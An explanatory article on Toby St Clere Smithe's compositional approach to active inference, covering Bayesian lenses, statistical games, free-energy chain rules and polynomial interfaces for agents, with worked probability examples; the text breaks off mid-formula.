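# Toby St Clere Smithe on compositional active inference and safer AI

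## Smithe's career and the ideas behind the work

Toby St Clere Smithe is a mathematician, trained in computational neuroscience, who uses category theory (the mathematics of things that compose) to work out how smaller parts might be combined into agents that perceive and act. Smithe's central claim for AI safety is that such agents would be easier to verify and constrain, because each part would come with a formal statement of its possible inputs and outputs. In *Structured Active Inference*, an extended abstract announcing work in progress, Smithe (2024) calls formally checkable plans of action "an important step towards safe artificial agents". The theorems behind the abstract cover only how Bayesian inference behaves when one chains statistical models together.

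### From Oxford neuroscience to VERSES

Smithe began as a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Experimental Psychology, in a centre for theoretical neuroscience run by Simon Stringer. The project was to understand the brain's "cognitive map", its internal representation of how the world is laid out. Very little of that project survives in the finished thesis. Smithe (2022), in *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Account of the Bayesian Brain*, explains that there turned out to be no coherent framework for it, since each research group had its own language and questions. Smithe (2021), in *Compositional Active Inference*, a May 2021 talk, expressed the same dissatisfaction by asking how models plug together, how groups can translate each other's ideas, and how everyone can stop reinventing concepts.

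Smithe also had a more specific frustration with research on predictive coding, the theory that brain circuits carry predictions in one direction and prediction errors in the other. Modellers stack these circuits into hierarchies, and the quantity that governs two adjacent layers is the sum of the quantities that govern each. Yet according to Smithe, researchers typically derive the equations for the whole stack from scratch every time.

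In 2018 Smithe attended a workshop in Oxford on open games, a version of game theory in which small games plug into larger ones, and noticed that open games and predictive coding had the same abstract structure, in which something flows forward and something else flows back. Smithe says that making this precise took longer than it should have. Through the 2019 Adjoint School, a training programme in applied category theory, Smithe began working with Brendan Fong, Bruno Gavranović, David Spivak, David Jaz Myers and Sophie Libkind, and occasionally with Jules Hedges and David "davidad" Dalrymple. Smithe and Dalrymple had met well before Dalrymple wrote the programme thesis for Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

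The Foundational Questions Institute then funded Smithe to concentrate on the category theory of approximate inference, through a grant paid via the Topos Institute, a non-profit research institute with a base in Berkeley. *Compositional Active Inference I* (Smithe, 2021), the first paper in a planned series, lists Topos as Smithe's affiliation. Smithe had a draft of the thesis ready in December 2022, but decided shortly before submission that one central construction could be much better, and rewrote it. Bibliographies therefore list the thesis under 2022, although its title page gives Trinity term 2023.

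By November 2022 Smithe had also joined the research lab of VERSES, an AI company that builds on active inference, and had co-written its white paper, *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022). VERSES also supported the work on *Structured Active Inference* financially. The bibliographic record *Toby St Clere Smithe* lists at least 15 papers since 2018, the most recent of which is *AutoBayes* (Smithe and Perin, 2025). *AutoBayes* presents a framework for assembling approximate Bayesian inference from reusable pieces and leaves the software implementation for future work. Smithe's last documented position, in March 2025, was at VERSES Research.

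### Categories, channels and composition

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. When one arrow ends at the object where another begins, the two chain together into a third arrow. Every object has an arrow to itself that does nothing, and a chain of three or more arrows gives the same result whichever adjacent pair is combined first. Anything that meets these requirements is a category, so the objects may be sets and the arrows functions, or the objects may be types of data and the arrows programs.

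In Smithe's work the arrows are usually channels. A channel is a conditional probability distribution treated as a random map: feed in an input, and out comes an output with certain odds. Suppose that rain causes heavy traffic with probability 0.8 and dry weather does so with probability 0.3. That is a channel from weather to traffic. Suppose also that a bus runs late with probability 0.7 in heavy traffic and 0.1 in light traffic, which gives a channel from traffic to punctuality. Writing the first channel as c and the second as d, one chains them by summing over whatever might happen in the middle:

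(d • c)(z | x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> d(z | y) · c(y | x)

On a rainy day the bus is late with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. On a dry day the probability is 0.28. The result is a channel directly from weather to punctuality, which can be chained to a third channel, such as one from punctuality to missed meetings.

Composing channels this way keeps repairs local. If the city opens a bus lane, only the second channel changes, and the formula produces the new whole without any change to the first. Mismatches also show up early, because a channel whose input is traffic cannot take a temperature. Smithe relies heavily on this second advantage and hopes for a "well-typed" cognitive science, in which researchers declare what kind of thing each component takes and returns, much as programmers do. Category theory also has a standard notion of translation, the functor, which carries one category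 into another so that translating two parts and then joining them gives the same result as joining them first and then translating. Smithe uses functors to pass from a statistical model to a dynamical system, such as a neural circuit, that could carry out the inference.

The rules of composition determine how components fit together, but the modeller still has to make each component accurate and choose where to divide the model into components. The bus calculation, for example, assumes that weather affects punctuality only through traffic. If ice also keeps drivers from reaching the depot, the chained channel gives the wrong odds even though the arithmetic is right. This limitation matters for any safety argument that starts from composition.

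### Models, free energy and blankets

Active inference begins with an agent that cannot directly observe what it needs to know. Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, describe such agents as having internal generative models, which encode their beliefs about how hidden states of the environment cause their sensations. For example, someone in a windowless office might hear that the bus is late and wonder about the weather. This person's generative model is a prior belief about the weather plus the channel from weather to punctuality. The full model also covers how hidden states change over time and respond to the agent's actions. The process that actually generates the observations may differ from the agent's model.

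The office worker can use Bayes' rule to infer the weather from the late bus. If rain and dry weather were equally likely beforehand, a late bus raises the probability of rain to 0.29 / 0.43, or about 67 per cent. The denominator is the overall probability of a late bus, and computing it means summing over every hidden state. This example has only two hidden states, but a realistic model has far too many to sum over.

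Variational free energy offers a way around that sum. One picks some candidate belief q about the hidden states z, and scores it against the observation x:

F(q) = E<sub>z∼q</sub>[ −log p(x | z) ] + D<sub>KL</sub>(q ‖ prior)

The first term is large when the candidate belief explains the observation badly. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in this case the candidate from the prior. For the office worker, certainty that it is dry scores 1.97 (using natural logarithms), and certainty that it is raining scores 1.24. Leaving the belief at fifty-fifty scores 0.91. The exact Bayesian answer, a 67 per cent chance of rain, scores 0.84, the lowest possible score.

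Free energy also equals the divergence between q and the exact answer, minus log p(x). Since log p(x) does not depend on q, adjusting q to lower free energy moves the belief towards the exact answer without computing that answer first. In the 2021 talk Smithe describes free energy as an upper bound on the remaining error. This holds whenever observations are discrete, as with the bus, because −log p(x) is then never negative. For continuous measurements p(x) is a density and can exceed one, so this bound can fail. In both cases, free energy is never less than −log p(x), the "surprise" of the observation.

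So far this is a theory of perception. Active inference extends it to behaviour by letting the agent reduce the mismatch by changing what it observes. Smithe gives the example of a system that senses the ambient temperature, can move around, and has a prior sharply concentrated on a comfortable range. Similarly, a person in a chilly room could accept that it is cold, but if they expect strongly enough to be warm, the mismatch goes away only when they move closer to the radiator. Smithe lists other options too, including revising the structure of the model, changing one's own shape, and coupling with some part of the world in order to change it.

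The example also shows that, in this theory, an agent's preferences are strong prior beliefs about what it will observe, rather than a separate reward to maximise. Whoever sets the priors therefore sets the agent's goals, and a badly chosen prior gives it a bad goal. This makes it attractive to write the priors in a language that permits formal checks.

All this presupposes a boundary between agent and world. A Markov blanket is the set of boundary variables through which the two influence each other. Given the state of the blanket, observing the outside reveals nothing more about the inside. For example, the weather affects a thermostat only through its temperature sensor, and the thermostat affects the house only through the boiler switch, so the sensor reading and the switch together form its blanket. *As One and Many*, a 2025 paper on collective active inference, discusses collectives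 that have a blanket of their own and therefore count as agents themselves.

Standard models give an agent a fixed boundary, called a Markov blanket, with one set of possible observations and one set of possible actions. Smithe points out that even closing one's eyes breaks this assumption, since it changes which signals can arrive, and asks how to model a person getting on a bicycle. Smithe proposes replacing the blanket with a more general interface, in which the inputs an agent can receive depend on what it is currently doing.

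### Applied category theory and categorical cybernetics

Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane set out the basic concepts of category theory in 1945, for use in topology. Computer scientists and physicists later took them up, and there was occasional work in biology, linguistics and cognitive science. The first major meeting under the name Applied Category Theory took place in Leiden in 2018, the same year as the Oxford workshop that led Smithe to this research. Smithe entered the field roughly as its community was forming, and the thesis credits that community with making the work possible.

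One of its centres is the Mathematically Structured Programming group at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, where Hedges, Gavranović and Matteo Capucci worked on categorical cybernetics. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) uses "cybernetic" for processes that interact in both directions with an environment and also with a controller. It models them as parametrised optics. An optic is a process with a forward pass, a backward pass and some memory linking the two. Parametrising it adds a second set of connections, through which a controller supplies settings and receives feedback. In a neural network layer, for example, data go forward, corrections come back, and gradient descent acts as the controller by adjusting the weights.

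The benefit of keeping the controller separate is clearest in Capucci and colleagues' treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. They build the game as one component and the decision-makers as another, so the decision-makers can be replaced without changing the game. If two players maximise their own payoffs without communicating, the only solution is for both to defect. If a single agent makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the only solution is for both to cooperate. In a footnote, they add that agency on this account is a property of the model of a system rather than of the system itself.

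Smithe cites that paper but is neither an author of it nor cited in it. The two lines of work are closely related but use different controllers. The worked examples in the Strathclyde paper are gradient-based learners and game players, while Smithe's agents hold probabilistic beliefs and revise them, an approach first sketched for this community in a 2020 conference paper called "Cyber Kittens". There was also direct collaboration. In 2023, Dylan Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe published an account of how Bayesian inference composes, and *Compositional Active Inference II* (2022) cites joint work by Capucci, Gavranović and Smithe.

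Smithe's main contribution to the community was to bring active inference into it, using new constructions made for the purpose, chiefly Bayesian lenses and statistical games. Smithe also worked to bring category theory to neuroscientists, speaking about categorical active inference in March 2020 to the group of Karl Friston, the neuroscientist most closely associated with active inference, and writing a long opening chapter of the thesis to teach them category theory. In *active inference and category theory*, a short note last revised in June 2023, the philosopher David Corfield asks why one shouldn't combine the two subjects, and names Smithe as someone already doing so.

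By September 2024 there was enough interest for a dedicated workshop, Topos Institute's *ACT2Infer* (2024). Ten people, including Smithe, met in Berkeley for two and a half days. Libkind and Spivak organised the workshop, and the technology entrepreneur Emmett Shear funded it. Discussion ranged from toy models to governance and identity. In *Two takeaways from ACT2Infer*, Libkind (2024) described the main conceptual result as an account of active inference in terms of polynomial functors, a mathematical form for interfaces whose permitted inputs depend on the current output. Smithe and Spivak had been developing this idea for years. Smithe had used polynomials in this way since at least the 2021 talk, which drew on a 2020 paper by Spivak.

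## How Bayesian inference can be assembled from parts

The office worker who inferred rain from a late bus treated the whole route from weather to punctuality as one channel and inverted it in a single step. With dozens of stages, it would be more convenient to invert each stage separately and then join the results. Smithe (2020) proved in *Bayesian Updates Compose Optically* that inverting the stages one at a time, from the observation back towards the causes, gives the same answer as inverting the whole model, provided each stage uses the right prior.

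Smithe illustrates this with a visit to the cinema. The projector determines the picture on the whole screen, and the screen reflects light onto the viewer's retinas. The viewer's brain works backwards, first from the retinal signals to the patch of screen in focus, and then from that patch to the rest of the screen.

### Bayesian lenses and the chain rule

A Bayesian lens from X to Y is a pair (c, c′). The forward part c is a channel from X to Y, such as a model of how causes produce observations. The backward part c′ is a function that assigns to every prior π on X a channel c′<sub>π</sub> from Y back to X, which turns an observation into an updated belief. The lens is exact if every backward channel satisfies Bayes' rule:

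c′<sub>π</sub>(x | y) · (c • π)(y) = c(y | x) · π(x)

Here c • π is the pushed-forward prior, the prediction about Y that follows from π and c. All other lenses are approximate. In the thesis, Smithe defines lenses more loosely still, so the backward channel need not run between the same types of data as the forward one.

The name "lens" comes from database software, where a lens consists of one function that reads a field in a record and another that writes a new value back. Writing back requires the old record, just as updating a belief requires the old belief. If someone writes to the same field twice, only the second value remains. Smithe shows that even exact Bayesian lenses break this law of database lenses, because two Bayesian updates in a row both affect the final belief. They do obey a weaker law, that the belief stays the same if the observations match the prediction exactly.

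Now take a second lens (d, d′) from Y to Z. The composite lens has d • c as its forward part, and its backward part sends each prior π to c′<sub>π</sub> • d′<sub>c • π</sub>. Writing † for exact inversion, the chain rule for Bayesian inference is

(d • c)†<sub>π</sub> = c†<sub>π</sub> • d†<sub>c • π</sub>

In words, one inverts d at the pushed-forward prior and then inverts c at π. For discrete variables the proof takes one line. Let p(y) and p(z) be the probabilities that the prior implies for Y and Z:

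Σ<sub>y</sub> [c(y | x) π(x) / p(y)] · [d(z | y) p(y) / p(z)] = π(x) · Σ<sub>y</sub> d(z | y) c(y | x) / p(z)

The two brackets on the left are the inversions of c and d. The factor p(y) cancels, leaving Bayes' rule for the whole chain. It cancels only if d is inverted using the p(y) that results from π and c, so the prior has to be passed forward through c before the evidence can be passed back.

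Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe (2023), in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference*, compare the rule with backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each layer of a neural network contributes to its error. For a function f followed by a function g, with J standing for a matrix of derivatives and ᵀ for its transpose, backpropagation uses

J<sub>g∘f</sub>(x)ᵀ = J<sub>f</sub>(x)ᵀ · J<sub>g</sub>(f(x))ᵀ

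Both rules reverse the order of the stages. Both also need a forward pass, to find f(x) before differentiating g there, or c • π before inverting d. But Bayesian inversion sends back beliefs rather than the sensitivities that backpropagation sends. And unlike f(x), which is a single point, c • π is a whole distribution and can take a great deal of computation to find.

### A worked example

Suppose a machine has a worn bearing with probability 0.1. It overheats with probability 0.9 if the bearing is worn and 0.2 if it isn't. A warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if the machine is overheating and 0.1 if it isn't. Let X, Y and Z equal 1 when the bearing is worn, the machine is overheating and the light is on, respectively, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the light comes on.

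The forward pass gives a probability of overheating of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. That is the prior for inverting the light. The light comes on with overall probability 0.27 × 0.8 + 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.289, so

P(Y=1 | Z=1) = 0.216 / 0.289 ≈ 0.7474

The next step is to invert the first channel at the original prior. An overheating machine has a worn bearing with probability 0.09 / 0.27, or one third, and a cool machine with probability 0.01 / 0.73, or about 0.0137. The light leaves some doubt about whether the machine is overheating, so one averages over both cases:

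P(X=1 | Z=1) ≈ 0.7474 × 0.3333 + 0.2526 × 0.0137 ≈ 0.253

The direct calculation agrees. A worn bearing leads to a lit warning light with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and Bayes' rule for the whole chain gives 0.1 × 0.73 / 0.289 = 0.073 / 0.289 ≈ 0.253. (It is a coincidence of these numbers that a cool machine has the same probability.)

Using the wrong intermediate prior gives the wrong result. Someone who assumed a 50 per cent prior chance of overheating would calculate its probability given the light as 0.889 instead of 0.747, and would put the chance of a worn bearing at 29.8 per cent. The original prior matters just as much. On an old machine whose bearing has a 50 per cent prior chance of being worn, the same light raises that chance to about 75 per cent.

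The example also shows how much must be recalculated when one part is replaced. Installing a better warning light changes only the second inversion, so the figures of 0.3333 and 0.0137 still hold. Installing a better bearing also changes the prior on overheating, which changes the numbers in both inversions. The lens for the light doesn't need to be rewritten, because its backward part already covers every prior, but it does need to be evaluated again with the new one.

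### Impossible observations and correlated causes

Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. Any belief then satisfies the defining equation, so exact inversions are unique only up to events of probability zero, and the chain rule holds only up to such events. Braithwaite and colleagues remove the ambiguity by letting the type of the backward channel depend on the prior, so that the channel accepts only observations that could occur. They hope that a programming language could use such types to reject impossible observations before a program runs. Their construction requires every distribution to have a well-defined space of possible outcomes. Finite and Gaussian models meet this requirement, but they call it "quite a strong assumption in general".

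Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025), in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, approach a related problem differently. Updating on evidence means discarding the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. The rescaling factor depends on everything inside the part being updated, so this step is hard to do piece by piece. Jacobs and colleagues draw a shaded box around the part that needs rescaling, and work with distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one. Impossible evidence then yields zero instead of an arbitrary belief. They add a rule for removing the boxes to earlier rules for moving and merging them. They apply the method to Bayesian networks (models that link causes to effects by arrows), causal questions and counterfactuals. They also suggest that common updates could be computed in advance, for example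 in medicine.

Correlation causes a more serious difficulty. Inverting chained channels one at a time is exact, but models also place channels side by side, and inverting those separately loses information when their inputs are correlated. Suppose two machines have bearings from the same batch, so that either both are worn, with probability 0.1, or neither is. Both machines overheat. Inverting the two channels separately gives each bearing a one-in-three chance of being worn, and so an 11 per cent chance that both are. Inverting them together gives 0.081 / 0.117, or 69 per cent. The separate inversions are wrong because each uses only its own bearing's prior, which doesn't include the correlation between the two bearings.

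Smithe points this out in the thesis and derives a formula for the resulting error. Smithe and Perin add that, when one measures uncertainty with Shannon entropy, the loss is a mutual information, the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They also note that inversions don't have to be attached to the smallest parts. One could treat the two bearings as a single component with a joint inversion, which keeps the correlation but makes the model somewhat less modular.

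Braithwaite and colleagues consider a system that moves randomly between states, and ask how to learn its unknown transition probabilities from a record of its movements. Their diagram needs only a starting distribution, a transition channel, and operations that copy and delete information. General rules give the inversions of everything except the transition channel. To handle states seen only through a noisy sensor, one adds a sensor channel to each step. Exact inversion is still difficult because the diagram also carries the unknown probabilities alongside the changing state. The two are correlated, so the inversion has to track them jointly.

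### From lenses to statistical games

Exact inversion usually takes too much computation for realistic models. In *Compositional Active Inference I*, Smithe proposes chaining approximate inversions instead, which requires a way to score them. A statistical game is a Bayesian lens together with such a score, and Smithe has defined the score in three ways.

The 2021 version was a fitness function that depended on the lens's context, which consists of a prior and a rule for how the environment responds to each prediction. *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games* (Smithe, 2023) replaced this with a loss that depends only on the prior and the observation, and the thesis uses the same definition. The loss of a chain of two lenses is the second lens's loss at the pushed-forward prior plus the first lens's average loss, with each possible y weighted by the belief that the second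 lens returns.

This recipe suits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate and exact posteriors. The divergence for the whole chain is exactly the divergence at the second stage plus the average divergence at the first, so one can draw up a budget of errors part by part. There is a catch, in that the rule applies to beliefs about X and Y together. Ordinary composition sums over the middle variable, and the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. Smithe therefore introduced copy-composition, which keeps the middle variable:

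(d •² c)(y, z | x) = d(z | y) · c(y | x)

At first, this was a way to make the chain rule hold. Smithe (2024), in *Copy-composition for probabilistic graphical models*, gave it an independent justification by relating it to Bayesian networks and to factor graphs, whose links have no direction. *An Algebraic Approach to Moralisation and Triangulation of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), by other researchers, uses a broader version in which the outputs of one part need only overlap with the inputs of the next.

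Free energy fits the 2023 recipe less well, as the warning light example shows. With exact inversions, the free energy of the whole model is the surprise of seeing the light, −log 0.289, or 1.241. The recipe gives 1.241 for the second stage alone and adds an average of 1.058 for the first, for a total of 2.299. The extra 1.058 is the average surprise of the machine's temperature, which nobody observed. It appears because the second stage already includes a term for its prior on overheating, and the first stage counts overheating again. Smithe proves in the thesis that the mismatch always takes this form, and classes free energy as composing only "laxly", meaning that the parts match the whole once one keeps a record of the difference.

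### The chain rule for free energy

Smithe and Perin fix the double counting in *AutoBayes*. They state that the definitions in the thesis and the 2023 paper "don't yield the well-behaved compositional structure" of the new one. A statistical game now has four components: the two parts of the lens, an energy l and an entropy H. For a lens with no hidden intermediate variables, its loss, a generalised free energy, is

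F<sub>c</sub>(π, y) = E<sub>x∼c′<sub>π</sub>(y)</sub>[ l<sub>c</sub>(x, y) ] − H<sub>c</sub>(π, y)

In the standard case, l<sub>c</sub>(x, y) is −log c(y | x), and H is the Shannon entropy of the belief that the backward channel returns. The prior now enters only once, at the start of the chain, as a separate game with energy −log π(x) and no entropy, instead of appearing in the energy of each stage.

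Energies add because they concern particular values. The probability of y and z given x is a product, c(y | x) · d(z | y), and the logarithm turns it into a sum:

l<sub>dc</sub>(x, y, z) = l<sub>c</sub>(x, y) + l<sub>d</sub>(y, z)

Entropies concern beliefs, and what one should believe about the bearing depends on whether the machine is overheating. If it is, the remaining uncertainty about the bearing is 0.637. If it isn't, the figure drops to 0.072. The light doesn't settle which case applies, so one has to average the two:

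H<sub>dc</sub>(π, z) = H<sub>d</sub>(c • π, z) + E<sub>y∼d′<sub>c • π</sub>(z)</sub>[ H<sub>c</sub>(π, y) ]

Combining these two rules gives the chain rule for free energy:

F<sub>dc</sub>(π, z) = F<sub>d</sub>(c • π, z) + E<sub>y∼d′<sub>c • π</sub>(z)</sub>[ F<sub>c</sub>(π, y) ]

In the machine example, attaching the prior to the first stage gives that stage a free energy of 1.309 if the machine is overheating and 0.315 if it isn't, which averages to 1.058. The light contributes another 0.183, so the total is 1.241, which is exactly the surprise of seeing the light.

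This improves on the thesis, since one can now write down the objective for a large model by adding up local terms. It also addresses Smithe's old complaint that researchers derive the equations for each hierarchy from scratch. The definition needs a minor technical fix, because it requires energies and entropies to be non-negative. That suits discrete variables, but negative log densities and the entropies of continuous variables can fall below zero.

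### Training the parts, and what it costs

Smithe and Perin write that their chain rule reduces optimising a complex model to optimising its parts, as long as priors and posteriors pass correctly between them. Without this condition, the result can be wrong. If an engineer adjusts the inversion of the warning light to minimise only the light's local free energy, the best setting is a 0.889 probability of overheating, the same wrong answer that a fifty-fifty prior gives. The engineer gets the correct answer of 0.747 only by also counting the first stage's free energy, which is 1.309 for overheating and 0.315 for staying cool.

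The same problem affects gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter to lower the free energy. Changing the second inversion changes which values of y the first stage has to explain, and changing the first channel changes the prior that the second stage receives. Gradients computed separately for each part miss both effects, so joining them does not, in general, give the gradient of the whole. The analogy with backpropagation fails here, because the chain rule of calculus is exact. Smithe and Perin acknowledge that gradients compose only laxly and say that an implementation can account for the missing terms.

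Pushing priors forward also takes a lot of computation. Smithe and Perin avoid some of it by keeping the intermediate variables when they compose models, so they don't have to sum over them. But each inversion still needs a prior on its own inputs, and computing that prior requires the sum. By their account, this takes about as much computation as exact inversion, which approximate methods are supposed to avoid. They suggest approximating the priors too, with established methods that pass messages between neighbouring variables. Choosing convenient families of distributions, such as Gaussians, would make many calculations easier, but a prior that starts in such a family generally no longer belongs to it after being pushed through a channel. One would then have to replace it with the closest member of the family, adding another approximation at each stage.

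*AutoBayes* would sit above existing probabilistic programming languages, in which users write statistical models as programs. Some of these languages require the user to supply a separate "guide" to the inference, whose structure is only weakly linked to the model's. Chaining Bayesian lenses would produce an inversion that Smithe and Perin describe as "structured correctly by construction". That guarantee covers only how the pieces fit together, so a poor local approximation remains poor after composition, and the free energy reveals it.

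The paper's examples reconstruct known methods, from mixtures of Gaussians to Bayesian deep learning. One example is expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden variables. To reconstruct it, one sets the entropies to zero, averages the energy under the current belief about the hidden variables, and adjusts the parameters to lower that average. These examples show that the framework is broad enough to describe existing practice, but they do not test whether it makes inference faster or more accurate. Smithe and Perin say their next concern is a software implementation. No follow-up paper with code or experiments appears to have come out since March 2025, although unpublished code may exist. It is therefore still an open question how well the approximations work across a long chain.

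## How Smithe models agents and groups of agents

A statistical game scores an inference but doesn't specify what performs it or what happens afterwards. In a July 2020 talk, *Cyber Kittens or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (Smithe, 2020), Smithe asked, "How can we construct a system that plays the games that we study?" Smithe has since answered this question in several stages. In the latest version, an agent is a pair of machines joined at a formal boundary. One models the world, and the other infers what is going on and chooses what to do.

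### From games to systems that run in time

The published version of the talk, *Cyber Kittens* (Smithe, 2021), builds on open games, which have strategies and payoffs but do not describe how anything changes over time. Smithe therefore paired each game with a dynamical system that plays it. The pair counts as a cybernetic system only if the dynamics have a resting point that corresponds to a solution of the game. Smithe includes action in one example, where each action leads the environment to produce a new sensory state. The example treats beliefs about sensations as independent of beliefs about actions, so it loses correlations, just as inverting the two bearings separately did.

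A year later, in *Polynomial Life* (Smithe, 2021), Smithe called the earlier account's notion of dynamics "ill-defined" and its notion of action "overly abstract". Smithe added in the slides for that paper, *Polynomial Life and the Structure of Adaptive Systems* (Smithe, 2021), that there had been no good way to talk about interacting systems.

In *Polynomial Life*, a system acts by changing its configuration. For example, a hedgehog that rolls into a ball changes its shape and therefore which signals can reach its soft underside. The system's internal model predicts both the system's configuration and the signals it will receive. To act, the system draws a configuration from that prediction and adopts it. Smithe warns against making the priors that serve as the system's goals completely certain, because the system would then stop updating its beliefs and act without regard to its surroundings.

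The same paper replaces the pairing of games and dynamics with a functor from one to the other, which Smithe calls a doctrine. *Compositional Active Inference II* works this out in detail. Each part of a model becomes a machine with an internal state. The machine outputs a Bayesian lens at every moment and uses the prior and observation it receives to update its state.

The simplest case is the Laplace doctrine, which assumes narrow Gaussian distributions and moves the state downhill on free energy. Suppose a system expects a temperature of 20 degrees, its sensor reads 24, and both have a variance of 1. With a step size of 0.25, its estimate x changes by the rule

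x<sub>new</sub> = x + 0.25 · [(24 − x) − (x − 20)]

The estimate starts at 20, goes to 21, 21.5 and 21.75, and settles at 22, the exact Bayesian answer. The two terms in the bracket are prediction errors, so the resulting equations look like the circuits of predictive coding. A second doctrine, Hebb-Laplace, also adjusts the weights that determine the predictions, much as synapses change in learning. Because each doctrine is a functor, a modeller can work out the dynamics of each layer once and then join them. But the paper covers only inference within a single system, and Smithe left interacting agents to later parts of the series.

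### An agent as a model and a controller

Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* (June 2024) returned to agents that act. Its constructions are in appendices, which Smithe says "sketch the key structures". Smithe promised a full paper "soon", but none appears to have come out by December 2026.

To put Smithe's bicycle question in its simplest form, suppose that an agent on foot can walk or mount the bicycle, and an agent that is riding can pedal, brake or dismount. The interface is the polynomial

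p = y² + y³

Each term stands for a configuration, and its exponent is the number of inputs allowed in that configuration. The letter y is only a placeholder. In general, an interface has the form Σ<sub>i</sub> y<sup>p[i]</sup>, where p[i] is the set of inputs allowed in configuration i. The fixed boundary of standard active inference would be 2y⁵, with two possible observations and all five actions available in both. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses polynomials of the same form for software agents and describes a capability by its interface instead of its weights.

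In *Polynomial Life*, the inputs were signals arriving at the body. In the 2024 construction, the interface belongs to the agent's generative model, so the input is an action and the output is a predicted observation.

The generative model is a machine on this interface, with a set of hidden states, an output map and a random update. Suppose the bicycle agent has three hidden states: on foot, riding steadily and wobbling. The output map sends the first to "on foot" and the other two to "riding". The update is a channel that takes a state and a permitted action to the next state. For example, mounting might lead to a steady ride with probability 0.8 and a wobble with probability 0.2. The modeller must specify the update for 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 pairs of state and action. A fixed interface would require 15, including braking while on foot.

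The output map has to be deterministic, because a random output would make it unclear which actions are allowed. Smithe can still model noisy observations by storing the observation as part of the state and moving the randomness into the update.

The controller is a second machine, on what Smithe calls the dual interface, written [p, y]. It takes the observed configuration as input and outputs a rule that assigns a permitted action to every configuration. For the bicycle there are 2 × 3 = 6 possible rules and two observations, so the dual interface is 6y². The fixed interface would allow 5 × 5 = 25 rules, 19 of which include an impossible action. The controller's state is a belief about the hidden states, such as an 80 per cent chance that the ride is steady. One part of the controller updates this belief when an observation arrives, and another uses it to select an action. Joining the controller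 to the model leaves no input unconnected, so the agent can run the two forward together to predict the consequences of its actions.

Smithe defines an agent as such a pair. The definition specifies the kinds of input and output each part has, but not how well the part works. A controller that ignores every observation and always brakes when riding would satisfy the definition. Active inference also requires the controller's updates to approximate Bayes' rule and its choices to minimise expected free energy, a forward-looking version of free energy.

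### Typed policies

In standard active inference, any sequence of actions is a policy. In Smithe's version, each action must be permitted in the situation that the previous one leads to, which makes the policy "typed", by analogy with programs whose operations accept only certain kinds of data. Suppose an agent can walk or mount a bicycle when it is on foot, and can pedal, brake or dismount when it is on the bicycle. Only mounting and dismounting move it between these two situations. If the agent starts on foot, only 5 of the 25 two-step sequences of these actions are typed policies, and only 89 of the 3,125 five-step sequences are.

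The polynomial y² + y³ lists the permitted actions but not their destinations, so checking these sequences also requires the model, which supplies the destinations. Alternatively, one can build the interface from a category, with situations as objects and actions as arrows, so that every action has a destination. A policy is then a chain of arrows, and one checks it by confirming that each arrow begins where the last one ended.

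The check is harder when outcomes are uncertain. If mounting fails one time in ten, an agent committed to "mount, then pedal" will sometimes try to pedal while standing on the pavement. The controller avoids this because it chooses its second action after seeing which configuration it is in, and its rules never call for a forbidden action. A fixed sequence is certain to be valid only if every possible outcome of each action permits the next.

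### Managers and agents that change themselves

Smithe builds a group by first placing several agents side by side. Their models update independently, so any coordination has to come from how the agents are connected. A fixed connection sends outputs one way and inputs the other. The connection can also be what Smithe calls a manager, a system whose state determines how the other agents are wired together.

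For example, two people might ride a tandem, one steering and the other pedalling, while a manager coordinates them. The manager's model translates a high-level action, such as turning left, into a steering action and a pedalling action for the riders' models. It also combines their predicted observations into one prediction for the tandem. In the controllers, information flows the opposite way. The manager turns an observation of the tandem into an observation for each rider, and the riders update their beliefs and choose actions. The manager then uses those choices to update its own belief and select the next high-level action. From outside, the tandem has a single interface and looks like one agent, which can be managed as part of a larger group.

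The manager supplies actions to the riders' *models*, but each rider's own policy chooses what the rider does, so the manager has less authority than its name suggests. The types alone don't force the supplied and chosen actions to agree, so a modeller would have to add that requirement.

Smithe says the composition is "in principle" fully automatable and that existing hierarchical models in active inference are a special case, but leaves the reader to check the details. Smithe's modeller creates the group's boundary by choosing the manager, whereas in *As One and Many* the group has to maintain its own blanket. *Polynomial Life* already outlined how to build a model of a corporation from models of its employees, but the slides list the goals of such a composite as an open question.

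Smithe's last construction models agents that change their own structure. The bicycle interface includes riding from the start, so it suits an agent whose designer already knows about bicycles. For other cases, Smithe forms a category in which each object is an interface paired with a model on it, and each arrow is a change from one pair to another. An agent on an interface derived from this category would predict both a structure and the observations to expect under it, and its policy would be a sequence of changes to that structure. Smithe suggests that such an agent, by minimising free energy, might seek the structure that best explains its observations.

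The bicycle example shows a difficulty with this sketch. An arrow between models must respect their dynamics, so acting and then translating the state has to give the same result as translating and then acting. Suppose an agent's model covers only walking. To map it into the model with both configurations, the new action, mounting, has to be interpreted as an action the old model already has, and the only one is walking. The old model then predicts that mounting leaves the agent on foot, while the new one predicts that the agent ends up on the bicycle, so no such arrow exists. There is an arrow in the other direction, which discards the bicycle. Smithe lists "model expansion" among the changes covered, but gaining an ability such as cycling would need a looser kind of arrow than the appendix defines.

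### Whether action composes

These constructions show how to connect agents. It is a separate question whether agents that each minimise their own free energy also minimise that of the whole. Tull, Kleiner and Smithe (2023), in *Active Inference in String Diagrams*, prove a result about this for finite models. They give each component its own variational free energy, and show that when two components are chained,

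F(whole) = F<sub>1</sub>(q<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>) + F<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>2</sub>, o<sub>2</sub>)

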